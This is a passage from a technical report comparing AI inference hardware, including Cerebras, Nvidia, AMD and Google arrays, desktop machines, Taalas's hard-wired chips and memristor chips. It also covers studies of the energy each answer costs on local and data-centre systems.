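A wafer also concentrates heat. The older CS-3 drew about 25 kW for one wafer, too much for air cooling. Xie and colleagues estimate that a CS-4 rack with three wafers draws 125 to 135 kW, or about 43 kW per wafer. ServeTheHome infers about 54 kW per wafer from Cerebras' statements, which would bring the rack to about 160 kW. The CS-4 rack has no pump or heat exchanger because Cerebras expects the building to supply the cooling liquid.

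### The OpenAI contract

Cerebras announced an agreement in January 2026 to provide 750 MW of its systems for OpenAI's customers (Cerebras, 2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) reports that Cerebras will host the machines itself and build them in stages through 2028. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing a company filing, reports that the deal is worth more than $20 billion and includes an option on a further 1.25 GW.

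Very little of this scale follows from the wafer's design. Holding Model B's parameters takes four CS-4 racks, which draw about 0.5 MW. If all 750 MW went to such racks, they could hold more than 1,400 copies of the model. The number of people OpenAI wants to serve explains the power beyond the first 0.5 MW.

Data centres have become the bottleneck for Cerebras. In November 2026 the German report *Cerebras Quartalszahlen* described the company as behind schedule on the contract because it lacked them. Cerebras had by then contracted 700 MW of data-centre power for delivery by the end of 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Rival Cerebras Rallies 13% After-Hours As Q4 Sales Forecast Blows Past*. CNA's *Cerebras shares jump 17% on upbeat annual forecast, easing AI jitters* reports that Cerebras could not support a broad release of OpenAI's fastest service tier. Cerebras's cloud now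 uses AMD's GPUs to process prompts, so the company, like Nvidia, combines SRAM chips with GPUs.

### GPU racks from Nvidia and AMD

Nvidia, AMD and Google use HBM as their chips' main memory. Three or fewer of their newest chips can hold either reference model, but the manufacturers still join the chips in large groups. The table shows the generation they scheduled for 2026. Peak figures come from CUDO Compute's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin* for Nvidia, ServeTheHome for AMD and heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* for Google. Link speeds count both directions. The last column applies the break-even formula to 4-bit parameters and 4-bit arithmetic.

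| Array | Chips | Memory per chip | Memory in the array | Memory bandwidth per chip | Link speed per chip | Break-even batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 288 GB | 20.7 TB | 22 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s | about 400 |
| AMD Helios | 72 | 432 GB | 31 TB | 23.3 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s | about 430 |
| Google TPU 8i pod | 1,152 | 288 GB | about 330 TB | 8.6 TB/s | 2.4 TB/s | about 290 |
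| Google TPU 8t superpod | 9,600 | 216 GB | about 2,000 TB | 6.5 TB/s | 2.4 TB/s | about 480 |

In an NVL72, nine trays of switches connect each GPU to all the others, so software can treat the rack as one GPU. Outside the rack, Nvidia's Ethernet network carries up to 1,600 gigabits per second per GPU, about a ninth of what the links inside the rack carry in each direction. A mixture-of-experts model can therefore spread its experts over 72 GPUs with little delay, but it slows down if they extend into a second rack. AMD's Helios has the same number of GPUs and the same total link speed, and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 takes the same approach with 384 chips.

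These racks are built to pool many users. With Model B, an agent's conversation of 96,300 tokens takes up 6.7 GB. Two Rubin GPUs can hold the model and have 76 GB left, enough for 11 conversations, or five or six per GPU. NVIDIA also offers servers with eight Rubin GPUs, which would have room for 267 conversations, or 33 per GPU. A full rack has room for about 3,000, or 42 per GPU. Most of the memory saving therefore comes with the first eight GPUs, and the rack's remaining advantage is mainly its links.

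The 3,000 conversations that fit in memory would not keep the rack's arithmetic units fully busy. With Model B's ratio of total to active parameters, reaching the break-even batch of 400 tokens per expert takes about 12,400 requests, four times what the memory can hold at this length. Shorter conversations or a more compact cache would narrow the gap.

Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks are already on the market. Asianet Newsable's *Super Micro Starts Shipping Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 Racks* describes a larger design that joins 16 of them, for a total of 1,152 GPUs. Reports differ on the schedule for AMD's Helios. Data Center Frontier's *AMD Helios Takes AI Infrastructure Fight to Rack Scale* reports that it is in production, with deployments starting in the second half of 2026. The Next Web expects only engineering samples in that period and mass production in the second quarter of 2027.

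### Google's pods

Google has split its eighth generation of TPUs into one chip for inference, the TPU 8i, and one for training, the TPU 8t. Each can also do the other's job, but less efficiently.

A TPU 8i pod is built from boards of four fully connected chips. Eight boards form a group, and 36 groups form the pod of 1,152 chips. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that this layout more than halves the longest path between two chips in the network, which reduces delays. Two of these chips can hold Model B, so the pod, like the GPU racks, exists to serve many users at once. It has as many chips as Nvidia's 16-rack design, but Google's fast links connect chips across the whole pod, while Nvidia's connect only chips in the same rack.

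The TPU 8t superpod is much larger, at 9,600 chips, because it is built for training. Google wants to shorten the development of a leading model from months to weeks, which requires a great deal of arithmetic at once. A superpod's peak speed equals that of about 48 Vera Rubin racks. Memory capacity cannot be the reason for its size, since it could hold Model B's parameters 4,000 times over. While training one model, the chips have to combine their results repeatedly, so a single fault can hold up thousands of them. Google uses optical switches to route data around failed parts, and aims to keep the superpod doing useful work more than 97% of the time.

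A network called Virgo joins superpods into larger systems. StorageReview reports that it connects more than 134,000 chips in one data centre. Few organisations train models large enough to need even one superpod.

### The smallest useful unit of each design

Power figures are less complete than those for memory and speed. Epoch AI puts the power draw of the processors in an NVL72 rack at over 100 kW. The Rubin version still holds 72 GPUs, each with 3.5 times the arithmetic speed of a Blackwell B200, so it very probably draws more. Helios has the same number of GPUs with similar speeds, which suggests a similar power draw. NVIDIA says only that LPX racks share the same limits on power and cooling, and Vahdat gives no power figure for Google's pods.

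All these systems use liquid cooling, but some need colder liquid than others. At Cerebras' site in Oklahoma, a large chiller plant supplies the CS-3 wafers with water at about 21°C. The Vera Rubin rack accepts water at up to 45°C, so its operators can run without chillers for more of the year.

The chip counts in the table cover only the memory needed to store the parameters, at 8 bits per parameter for Model A and 4 for Model B. Conversations need additional memory.

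| Design | Smallest useful unit | Power of that unit | Liquid cooling | Chips for Model A | Chips for Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groq 3 LPX | One rack of 256 LPUs, plus GPUs | Up to the limit for an NVL72 rack, plus the GPUs | Yes | 140 | 1,000 (four racks) |
| Cerebras CS-4 | One rack of three wafers | 125–135 kW | Yes | 2 wafers | 12 wafers (four racks) |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | One server of 8 GPUs; the full rack has 72 | Probably well over 100 kW for the rack | Yes, at up to 45°C for the rack | 1 | 2 |
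| AMD Helios | One rack of 72 GPUs | Probably over 100 kW | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| Google TPU 8i | One board of 4 chips | No figure | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| Google TPU 8t | Thousands of chips, to train a leading model | No figure | Yes | 1 | 3 |

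## Chips that can run a model alone

A computer that runs a model by itself needs enough memory capacity and bandwidth, just as an array does. SRAM holds too little for large models, since even a whole Cerebras wafer has only 44 GB. Most stand-alone machines therefore use ordinary DRAM and run more slowly, while a few unusual designs avoid reading the parameters at all.

### Shared-memory computers

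In an ordinary PC, the main processor has its own DRAM, and the graphics card has a faster but much smaller memory. In a shared-memory computer, the main processor and the graphics cores use the same pool of DRAM, usually of the low-power LPDDR5 type, and most of that pool is available for a model. The computer gets its bandwidth by reading many memory chips in parallel. By Ma and Patterson's figures, eight LPDDR5 modules together hold 128 GB, provide about 410 GB/s of bandwidth and draw 24 W. One HBM4 stack has four times the bandwidth but holds only 48 GB.

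Apple's M4 Max, a 2024 processor for laptops and small desktops, comes with up to 128 GB of memory and reads it at 546 GB/s. Model A takes 70 GB, which leaves 58 GB for conversations, the operating system and other programs. The chip can generate at most 546 ÷ 70, or 7.8, tokens per second for one user, which is about reading speed. In a conversation of 128,000 tokens, it has to read another 43 GB for every token, and the maximum drops below 5 tokens per second. Model B takes 500 GB, so it doesn't fit.

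The next table applies the same two formulas to other machines from 2025 and 2026. The speeds are ceilings, and real ones are lower.

| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | Model A, one user | Model B, one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia DGX Spark (small desktop) | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 3.9 tokens/s | does not fit |
| Apple M5 Max (laptop) | 128 GB | 614 GB/s | 8.8 tokens/s | does not fit |
| Apple M3 Ultra (desktop) | 512 GB | 819 GB/s | 11.7 tokens/s | 51 tokens/s |
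| Nvidia RTX 5090 (gaming card) | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | does not fit | does not fit |
| Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 (workstation card) | 96 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 25.6 tokens/s | does not fit |

The M3 Ultra runs Model B more than four times as fast as Model A, but Model B's parameters leave only 12 GB of memory for the operating system and the conversation combined.

Model A is also close to the worst case for a machine with 128 GB. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B has more parameters, 117 billion, but uses only about 5 billion of them per token. At roughly 4 bits each, all the parameters take up about 60 GB, and the chip reads about 3 GB per token. That puts the M4 Max's ceiling near 180 tokens per second. Even a third of that speed is enough for most work by one person. Developers can help people run models at home more by choosing such a design than Apple did by raising the bandwidth from 546 to 614 GB/s.

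Long prompts are a bigger problem for these computers. Processing a 10,000-token prompt with Model A takes about 1,400 trillion operations. The graphics cores of the M4 Max do fewer than 20 trillion per second, so the user waits at least 70 seconds for the first word, compared with less than a second on an H100 at full speed. The matrix arithmetic units that Apple added to the graphics cores of its M5 generation shorten this wait but barely speed up generating the response.

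The one advantage of the M4 Max's low arithmetic speed is that a small office, or one person with a dozen agents, could keep the machine fairly busy. At 20 trillion operations per second, its break-even batch is about 18 requests at 8 bits, compared with 295 for the H100.

### Gaming cards and neural processors

A gaming card has the opposite balance, with fast memory but little of it. Even at 4 bits, Model A takes up 35 GB, more than the RTX 5090's 32 GB. A user can leave part of the model in the PC's main memory, but the model then runs much more slowly. Suppose the card holds 32 GB of the 8-bit parameters and two DDR5 modules, which together read at about 102 GB/s, hold the other 38 GB. For each token, reading the card's share takes 18 milliseconds and reading the rest from main memory takes about 370. The PC therefore generates 2.6 tokens per second, a third of the M4 Max's speed, although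 the card's own memory is more than three times as fast as the M4 Max's.

Three such cards would hold Model A and could reach 77 tokens per second. But each draws up to 575 W, and few home computers have the space or the power supply for three.

Mixture-of-experts models split better between a card and main memory. The card holds the parameters that every token uses, and main memory holds the experts, since each token uses only a few of them. That makes the speed of the $10,000 server that Zhao and colleagues mention for DeepSeek-V3 plausible. Eight DDR5 modules, each with its own connection to the processor, hold 512 GB and read at about 410 GB/s. Even without a card, that memory would let Model B generate up to about 25 tokens per second.

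Makers of laptops, phones and small embedded computers also advertise neural processing units (NPUs), small accelerators built into or attached to the main processor. heise's *AI inference cast in silicon* puts current embedded NPUs at 10 to 90 trillion 8-bit operations per second. With two DDR5 modules, an NPU rated at 50 trillion has a break-even batch of about 245, nearly as high as the H100's. A single user runs a much smaller batch, so a higher rating shortens the wait for long prompts but hardly speeds up text generation.

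Small models need very little computing power. According to heise, a quantised version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, runs very slowly on a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist's computer the size of a bank card.

### What memory prices do to local machines

The price of ordinary DRAM fell for years but has risen steeply since late 2025. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes a two-year shortage of HBM and names inference as a main source of the demand. The same few manufacturers make HBM and ordinary DRAM, so the shortage has spread to the memory in laptops and desktops.

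Higher memory prices hurt local machines more than shared ones, because a local machine needs much more memory per person. Two H100s running Model A have 160 GB of memory and can hold 67 conversations of about 4,000 tokens, or 2.4 GB per conversation. An M4 Max has 128 GB for a single user. Each $1 increase in the price per gigabyte therefore adds $128 to the cost of the M4 Max machine and $512 to the cost of one that can hold Model B, but only $2.40 per conversation to the cost of the shared system. The HBM in the H100s costs more per gigabyte than the memory in the M4 Max, which narrows the difference in total cost but does not remove the advantage of sharing memory among many users.

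### Air-cooled cards for a company's server room

Many companies have a server room with electricity and air conditioning but no liquid cooling. *Power-efficient inference chips let enterprises own AI hardware* (Stevens, 2026) reports on Axelera, a chip company that started with low-power devices and now wants to sell to such companies. Its Europa chip has been shipping since September 2026. In November it presented a new design, Titania, which scales up to a 400 W chip and a 6 kW server. Ordinary company racks supply 20 to 30 kW with air cooling, so a Titania server can fit in the same rack as storage and network equipment. An NVL72 rack needs over 100 kW, so it can't go in such a room.

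Manuel Botija, Axelera's head of product, told Stevens that the server would perform like a leading data-centre GPU, and that companies are "locked out because of the cost and the power". He said a GPU rack costs at least $1 million. The performance claim is Axelera's own forecast for a design it has only just presented. The server's usefulness for large models will depend on its memory capacity and bandwidth.

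Suppose 20 people in an office use Model A at once, each with a 4,096-token conversation and wanting 20 tokens per second. By the formulas, the parameters and caches take 97 GB, and the system has to read all of it 20 times a second, which requires about 1.9 TB/s. One RTX Pro 6000 has slightly too little memory and bandwidth, while two have more than enough of both and draw up to 1.2 kW.

Model B, with a trillion parameters, is harder to run, but an office can already do it with six of the same cards in a room without liquid cooling. Together the cards hold 576 GB and read at 10.8 TB/s. If the 20 requests all used different experts, each step would read at most 320 GB, or 6.4 TB/s at 20 steps a second. The cards lack the fast links of a data-centre server, so communication between them would use up a good part of that margin. They would draw up to 3.6 kW.

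### A model fixed in silicon

Taalas, a company founded in Toronto in 2023, went much further in fitting the hardware to the task. Its first chip, the HC1, runs only one model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose parameters are part of the chip's physical structure.

AI Central explains that the parameters sit in read-only memory whose contents the factory fixes when it makes the chip. According to Ljubisa Bajic, who runs Taalas, a single transistor stores four bits and also does the multiplication that uses them. The chip never fetches parameters, because each one is already where the arithmetic happens. A smaller area of SRAM holds what has to change during use: the key-value cache and any low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that adjust a finished model to a particular task.

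The HC1 measures 815 square millimetres and has 53 billion transistors. TSMC makes it with a 6-nanometre process, several years behind the newest. It has no HBM and needs no liquid cooling. AI Central reports that each card draws about 200 W and that an air-cooled server with ten cards draws 2.5 kW.

Bajic reports about 17,000 tokens per second for each user in *The path to ubiquitous AI*. The company measured this itself, with prompts and answers of 1,000 tokens each. When heise tried the public chatbot, it saw almost 16,000, which gives the figure some outside support. For the same model, heise lists about 230 tokens per second on Nvidia's H200 and 1,936 on Cerebras' system. At 3 bits per parameter, the model takes up 3 GB. To write 17,000 tokens per second one after another, a chip with separate memory would have to read at least 51 TB/s, which is 15 times the bandwidth of an H100.

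#### What the HC1 gives up

Taalas stored some parameters at 3 bits and others at 6. Three bits can represent 8 values, six bits 64 and eight bits 256. Rounding each parameter to the nearest available value introduces small errors, which add up through the model's layers. Bajic concedes that the answers are somewhat worse than those of the same model on GPUs, and heise considers the effect on demanding tasks unclear. An HC1 owner who is unhappy with the answers can't switch to an 8-bit version of the model, which a GPU owner could do within minutes.

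Conversation length is another likely limit. At 16 bits, Llama 3.1 8B needs 131 KB of cache per token, so Taalas's test would need about 260 MB and a 128,000-token conversation 17 GB. Even Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU has only 0.5 GB of SRAM. Compressing the cache would help, but such a hard-wired chip suits short exchanges better than long documents or agents.

A new model requires a new chip. Taalas shortens the work by changing only two of the chip's roughly 100 layers, both in the metal wiring. Bajic says Taalas can put a model into hardware two months after receiving it, which is very fast for chip production. AI Central argues that this may be good enough, because companies that have tested a model and built software around it often keep it for months or years. That is a fair point about routine work, such as sorting customers' letters, but it is less convincing for programming or research,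 where a model two months old may already have a much better successor. Taalas has yet to show that it can keep to two months when it makes chips in large numbers, and the HC1 came out in February 2026 with a model from mid-2024.

Hard-wiring a model into a chip does not necessarily spread computing out. Taalas's HC1, a 200 W card, would fit in a desktop computer, but one person reads about 7 tokens per second and the card generates enough for more than 2,000 readers, so its owner has a strong reason to share it. heise reports that Taalas is aiming at data centres and has no interest in devices that run models locally.

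#### Large models still need several chips

Hard-wired parameters take up chip area, and the machines that print chips can expose only about 858 square millimetres at a time. The HC1 is already close to that limit. A larger model therefore needs more chips, each holding some of the layers. A mixture-of-experts design doesn't reduce the number of chips, because every expert takes up silicon.

The planned second generation, the HC2, should hold about 20 billion parameters per chip, according to *Toronto's Taalas Breaks Cover With a Hardwired AI Chip*. Dividing each model's parameters by the capacity of one chip gives the minimum:

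| Model | Parameters | HC1 chips | HC2 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 1 | 1 |
| Model A | 70 billion | 9 | 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 84 | 34 |
| Model B | 1 trillion | 125 | 50 |

These numbers are far lower than those for SRAM chips. Model A, for example, needs 140 of Nvidia's LPUs but would fit on the ten HC1 cards in one air-cooled server.

*Toronto's Taalas Breaks Cover With a Hardwired AI Chip* also reports a configuration of 30 chips that runs DeepSeek R1 at 12,000 tokens per second per user. It calls them HC1 chips, but that can't be right, because each would have to hold 22 billion parameters, which fits the HC2 instead. AI Central wrote that Taalas had yet to prove it could spread even a 70-billion-parameter model over several chips, so the R1 result was most likely a projection.

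The speed is hard to believe as well. At 12,000 tokens per second, a token takes 83 microseconds to pass through 30 chips, or 2.8 microseconds per chip, including the transfer to the next. A transfer between two Cerebras wafers takes two or three microseconds by itself, and Bajic lists the lack of high-speed links as an advantage of Taalas's design. Drafting several tokens at a time could make up part of the difference.

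Bajic promised a mid-sized reasoning model on the HC1 for spring 2026 and a leading model on the HC2 for the winter. The HC2 would use standard 4-bit numbers instead of the 3-bit format. Its date is now in doubt. AMD, which completed its purchase of Taalas in November, has not said which products will use the technology or when they will go on sale, according to *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026). AMD plans to use hard-wired chips alongside its Instinct GPUs, so they would be parts of a larger system.

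### Computing inside the memory

A different way to avoid moving parameters is to let a rewritable memory do the arithmetic. The usual design is a grid of wires with a memristor at every crossing. A memristor is a component whose electrical conductance can be set and then stays as it is, so it can store a parameter. To multiply a list of inputs by a table of parameters, the chip applies one voltage to each row of the grid. The current through each memristor equals voltage times conductance, and the currents in a column add up by themselves:

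current in column j = sum over all rows i of (voltage in row i × conductance at crossing i, j)

A grid with 256 columns produces 256 sums in one step, without fetching any parameters. The method is analogue, so every result contains some electrical noise. It also needs converters to turn digital inputs into voltages and the resulting currents back into numbers. Axelera's chips avoid the noise by using a digital version, which puts arithmetic circuits next to the memory cells.

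#### The memristor study

In summer 2026, engineers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and their colleagues published a test of such a chip in *Nature Communications*. The chip had to identify which European language a short text was in. UMass Amherst reports 95.24% accuracy with 90% fewer computing resources. Yi Huang, one of the engineers, explains in WAMC's *When AI moves to the edge* that the saving is relative to earlier systems of the same kind, so the figure does not measure the saving over an ordinary processor.

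An earlier paper on the same hardware shows how small the task is. Huang, Jaberi Rad and Xia (2025), in *Hardware-Algorithm Co-Design for Hyperdimensional Computing Based on Memristive System-on-Chip*, used a chip with ten grids of 248 by 256 memristors, about 635,000 in all. The system works in three steps:

1. It turns every three consecutive letters into a list of 81 ones and zeros.
2. Memristors with random conductances convert each list into 512 values, and the chip adds up the results for the whole text. No two memristors are quite alike, and the design uses these differences as its source of randomness.
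3. A table of 512 by 21 trained parameters gives a score for each of 21 languages, and the highest score wins.

That version reached 96.71% in a software simulation but only 90.71% when the chip did everything. Most of the loss came from noise in the second step. The later result of 95.24% closes much of the gap.

Model A has about 6.5 million times as many parameters as the trained part, which has 10,752. With one memristor per parameter, Model A would need about 110,000 of these chips. Noise would also be harder to control, because data in the language test passes through two grids in a row, while a model like Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with several multiplications in each.

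The scale hasn't grown much either. Karunaratne, Le Gallo and colleagues had already classified languages with 760,000 devices of another type, phase-change memory, in *In-memory hyperdimensional computing* (2019). The progress since then has been in putting the grids, the converters and a small processor on one chip. Huang writes that a reliable and affordable product will take further work by universities and industry.

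#### The CONVOLVE prototypes

CONVOLVE, a European research project led by Eindhoven University of Technology, began in 2022 and set out to make AI processing in small devices 100 times more energy-efficient. Besides computing in memory, it uses brain-inspired circuits called spiking neural networks. Their artificial neurons send a pulse only when their input passes a threshold, so the circuits use little energy when there is little input. This works well for a microphone that picks up silence most of the time. A language model runs computations in every layer for every token, so this approach saves less energy there.

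By April 2024, the project had shown its accelerators working only in simulation, according to CORDIS's *Seamless design of smart edge processors*. It has since made physical chips. IO+'s *New chip brings powerful AI right to your device* (2026) describes a prototype that combines programmable processors with in-memory and brain-inspired accelerators. The team measured the prototype's speed, energy use and accuracy on realistic tasks and presented the results at a conference in Spain in September 2026. Открытые системы's *Европейские исследователи разработали энергоэффективный чип для граничного ИИ* (2026) reports that the chip draws hundreds of milliwatts.

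Manil Dev Gomony, the lead researcher, told IO+ that users could question an AI model running on their own device. The project's published work concerns much smaller tasks. CORDIS lists speech quality, acoustic scene recognition and image processing, and the project publications listed there also cover siren detection, noise suppression and screening for an eye disease. Chips in this field typically hold tiny models. den Blanken (2026) compares several chips that recognise spoken keywords, with models of 3.7 to 60 kilobytes. Model A is more than a million times as large as the largest of these models.

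Even with ordinary memory added, such a chip would be too slow to run Model A usefully. Suppose it drew 300 milliwatts and read the model from LPDDR5. At about 59 picojoules per byte, reading the 70 GB needed for each token takes 4.1 joules, so the chip could produce only one token every 14 seconds even if it spent all its power on reading memory. A processor of this size is much better suited to the home devices that IO+ mentions, such as heat pumps and batteries that respond to electricity prices.

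## Comparing the energy use of large arrays and single devices

A machine that draws little power can still use a lot of energy per answer if it takes a long time to finish. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) compares the open-weight model MiniMax-M2.5 running the same command-line tasks on a desktop Mac with an M4 Max chip and on a server with eight H100s. The Mac drew about a quarter of the power, 295 W compared with the server's 1,151 W, but took 22.3 seconds per task compared with 2.0. It therefore used almost three times as much energy per task, 6.6 kilojoules compared with 2.3.

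### What a fair comparison needs

The same formula works for any machine:

energy per answer = (working power × working time + idle power × idle time) ÷ number of answers

A joule (J) is one watt for one second, and a watt-hour (Wh) is 3,600 joules. The large array and the single device should run the same model and give answers of the same quality, and their energy figures should cover the same parts of the machine.

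The model and its settings often affect energy use more than the hardware does. On one B200, Chung and colleagues measured 95 J for an average chat answer from Qwen 3 32B and 2,192 J for a hard problem with reasoning switched on. The reasoning answers were 11 times as long, and each token took twice the energy because long answers fill the memory and leave room for fewer requests at once.

*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs Across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* (Yang and Armour, 2026) reports tests of 86 open-weight models on six machines, always with full batches. On an RTX PRO 6000 workstation card, Granite 4.2 30B with reasoning used 27 times as much energy as Gemma 4 26B without it, and scored slightly lower. Moving the same models to three other machines changed energy use much less, to between 0.5 and 2.2 times the card's. So if a comparison changes both the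 model and the machine, the result may mostly reflect the difference between models.

Energy per token can also mislead, because it can make a model that gives needlessly long answers look efficient. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues, 2026) splits the energy of a request into a fixed part, mainly for reading the prompt, and a part that grows with each token of the answer. In a test of a small model on an H200, with 16 requests at once and prompts of about 4,000 tokens, lengthening the answers from 10 to 512 tokens cut the energy per token from 7.46 J to 0.72 J, because more tokens shared the fixed part. The energy per answer rose from about 75 J to 371 J.

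Energy comparisons can depend on which components the measurement covers. Yang and Armour tested the GB10, the chip in Nvidia's small DGX Spark desktop. The GPU part of the chip alone used 0.61 times the energy of the RTX PRO 6000 graphics card, but the whole package, including memory, used 1.03 times as much. The second figure is the fair comparison because the card's reading also includes its memory. On the same basis, the GH200, a server chip, used 0.73 times as much energy as the card, so the desktop chip used about 1.4 times as much as the server chip.

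The gap is small, and this is probably the best available evidence comparing local and data-centre hardware. But the GB10 achieved this result while handling up to 256 requests at once, a load one person would rarely produce.

A data centre also uses energy outside its accelerators. Yang and Armour cite Google's measurement that serving AI takes about 1.7 times the energy of the active accelerators when the rest of the servers, spare capacity and the building are included. Chung and colleagues put the accelerators' share at 50–70%, which makes the total 1.4 to 2 times the accelerators' energy. A desktop computer loses energy in its power supply but has no cooling plant.

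### The Intelligence per Watt study

Saad-Falcon and colleagues, at Stanford University and the company Together AI, asked how often a local device could answer the questions that people now send to data centres. They tested over 20 models on eight accelerators, using about 1 million questions. Each model uses at most 20 billion parameters per token. Half of the questions were real ChatGPT prompts from the WildChat collection. Nearly all the rest were reasoning questions, and under 4% came from two multiple-choice exams.

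For the chat prompts, another AI model compared each answer with one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model, and a win or a tie counted as success. The other questions had reference answers.

| Question set | Questions | GPT-OSS 120B alone | Best choice among local models |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (chat) | 500,000 | 88.9% | 97.8% |
| NaturalReasoning | 500,000 | 64.9% | 88.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam) | 12,000 | 80.4% | 92.4% |
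| SuperGPQA (graduate exam) | 26,500 | 51.5% | 77.0% |
| Reported overall | | 71.3% | 88.7% |

In 2023 the best local model reached only 23.2%. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also calculated intelligence per watt, the share of correct answers divided by average power. It rose 5.3-fold in two years, with better models contributing a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7.

The 71.3% is a good guide to what one model on one machine could do in late 2025. The 88.7% is harder to use because it assumes that someone always picks a local model that gets the question right, and no one can know in advance which model will. Luck also raises this figure when the group of models is large. If 20 models guessed blindly among ten exam options, at least one would be right 88% of the time. The overall figures are close to simple averages of the four rows, so the two exams carry about half the weight.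 For their energy simulation, Saad-Falcon and colleagues used a lower figure, 80.7%, the average of 98.4% for chat and 63.0% for reasoning.

#### The same model on local and cloud chips

Cloud chips were more energy-efficient than the M4 Max when running identical models one request at a time. In correct answers per joule, the measure reflected in electricity bills, Nvidia's B200 did 1.6 to 2.3 times better and SambaNova's SN40L did 6.5 to 7.4 times better. In correct answers per watt, the B200's advantage was as low as 1.4 times.

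The Mac figures in these ratios are uncertain. Dividing the success rates by intelligence per watt implies that the Mac drew about 350 W in the comparison with cloud chips, but 170 W in the comparison over time. If 170 W were right for all the models, the B200's advantage per joule would almost disappear. The response times, however, seem to understate the B200's advantage. They imply that it ran Qwen3-8B only 1.6 times as fast as the Mac, although the B200's memory is 15 times as fast.

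Batching makes a much larger difference. When the B200 handled 64 requests at once instead of one, it gave 11 to 20 times as many correct answers per joule. For Qwen3-8B, the energy per question fell from 6,449 J to 548 J, while the chip's power draw rose only from 255 W to 883 W.

Together, the two results show that a B200 handling 64 requests at once, as in a busy service, produced 28 to 31 times as many correct answers per joule as an M4 Max handling one. Even if the Mac actually drew half the reported power and the data centre used 1.7 times the energy of its accelerators, the B200 would still produce eight or nine times as many correct answers per joule.

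Phones used less energy than the Mac, at least with small models. An iPhone 16 Pro running a 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B used about 350 J per question, compared with 840 J on the M4 Max. However, the phone's user had to wait 37 seconds instead of 3.5, and 38.0% of the answers were correct instead of 44.5%.

#### Sending easy questions to small models

Saad-Falcon and colleagues then simulated a day with 80.2 million queries. In the baseline, Qwen3-235B answered all of them on H200s in batches of 16. In the alternative, a program called a router sent queries it classified as easy to one of four small models on M4 Max machines. Energy use fell by 80.4% with a perfect router, by 64.3% with one that was right 80% of the time, and by 48.4% with one that was right 60% of the time.

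The study attributes most of the saving to the smaller models rather than the local hardware. It did not simulate running the small models in the data centre, but its batching figures imply that this would have used even less energy than running them locally. The result therefore supports using small models, whether locally or in a data centre.

The 64.3% energy saving also looks too high. If 80.7% of questions suit a small model and the router correctly identifies 80% of those, 64.6% of questions move from the data centre to the Macs. A 64.3% saving would mean the Macs used almost no energy, unless the questions that moved had used unusually large amounts in the data centre. The simulation also assumes that every misrouted question goes to the large model. A real router sometimes sends a hard question to a small model, and the user gets a bad answer or has to ask again.

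#### Limits of the study

The main tests covered only standalone questions, and the chat prompts were all in English. Conversations, long documents and agents use far more memory and time per task. A small extra test with 245 agent tasks included the MiniMax runs described at the start. Running the same models, the Mac used 2.2 to 3.3 times as much energy per task as the eight H100s.

A model graded the chat answers, so any bias it has affects the results. The models tested date from October 2025 or earlier, and a tie with Qwen3-235B in 2025 is now a modest standard. Newer small models can answer more of the same questions, but people also ask AI systems to do harder things than they did then.

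### How much energy a batch saves

Other measurements agree that batching saves energy but not on how much.

| Measurement | Hardware | Change | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | H100 and B200 | Small to large batches | 3 to 5 times less per token |
| Saad-Falcon and colleagues | B200 | 1 to 64 requests | 11 to 20 times more correct answers per joule |
| Yang and Armour | Eight H100s | 1 request to full batches | 2.9 to 18.5 times less per token, 6.6 on average |
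| Vellaisamy and colleagues, short prompts | H100 and H200 | 1 to 16 requests | 6.3 times less per token |
| Vellaisamy and colleagues, long prompts | H100 and H200 | 1 to 16 requests | 1.2 times less per token |

The last two rows differ only in prompt length, 512 tokens in one and about 4,000 in the other. A long prompt keeps the arithmetic units busy by itself, so processing other prompts alongside it saves little energy. Vellaisamy and colleagues measured this with answers of only 10 tokens, so nearly all the work was reading the prompt. Sorting long documents into categories is a similar task, and a local device loses less efficiency on it by working alone. With answers of normal length, decode uses a larger share of the energy, and much of the benefit of processing prompts together should return.

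Quantisation should save energy for a single user, but the measurements conflict. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that going from 16 bits to 4 cut energy use by a factor of 3 to 3.5. Chung and colleagues found that 8-bit versions used more energy than 16-bit ones in all seven comparisons with batches of 8 to 16, by a median of 30%. The 8-bit versions reliably saved energy only in batches above 64. *Understanding Efficiency* (Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni, 2026) found that one 8-bit method often used two to three times as much energy during decode as 32-bit numbers. The extra energy probably comes from the additional steps for converting the numbers, which depend on the software.

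### Machines that wait

A large array has an energy advantage over a single device only while people are using it. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (Leitch, 2026) looks at what happens when they are not. Leitch timed several large open-weight models on a Mac Studio with an M3 Ultra chip as they did a specialised task, drawing cause-and-effect diagrams from a text. Leitch then estimated the energy from published power figures without metering it. A query took 5.9 to 10.3 Wh on the Mac and 1.6 Wh on a shared cloud service.

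The result reversed for a company with its own hardware. Leitch assumed that the machines worked 30% of the time and calculated 37 Wh per query for a server with two H100s and 19 Wh for the Mac. Both numbers are too high by a factor of about 2.3. The formula printed for the server gives 15.9 Wh. The Mac calculation assumes full power during idle hours, and using the stated idle power of 25 W gives 8.3 Wh. With these corrections, the Mac still uses just over half as much energy per query as the server.

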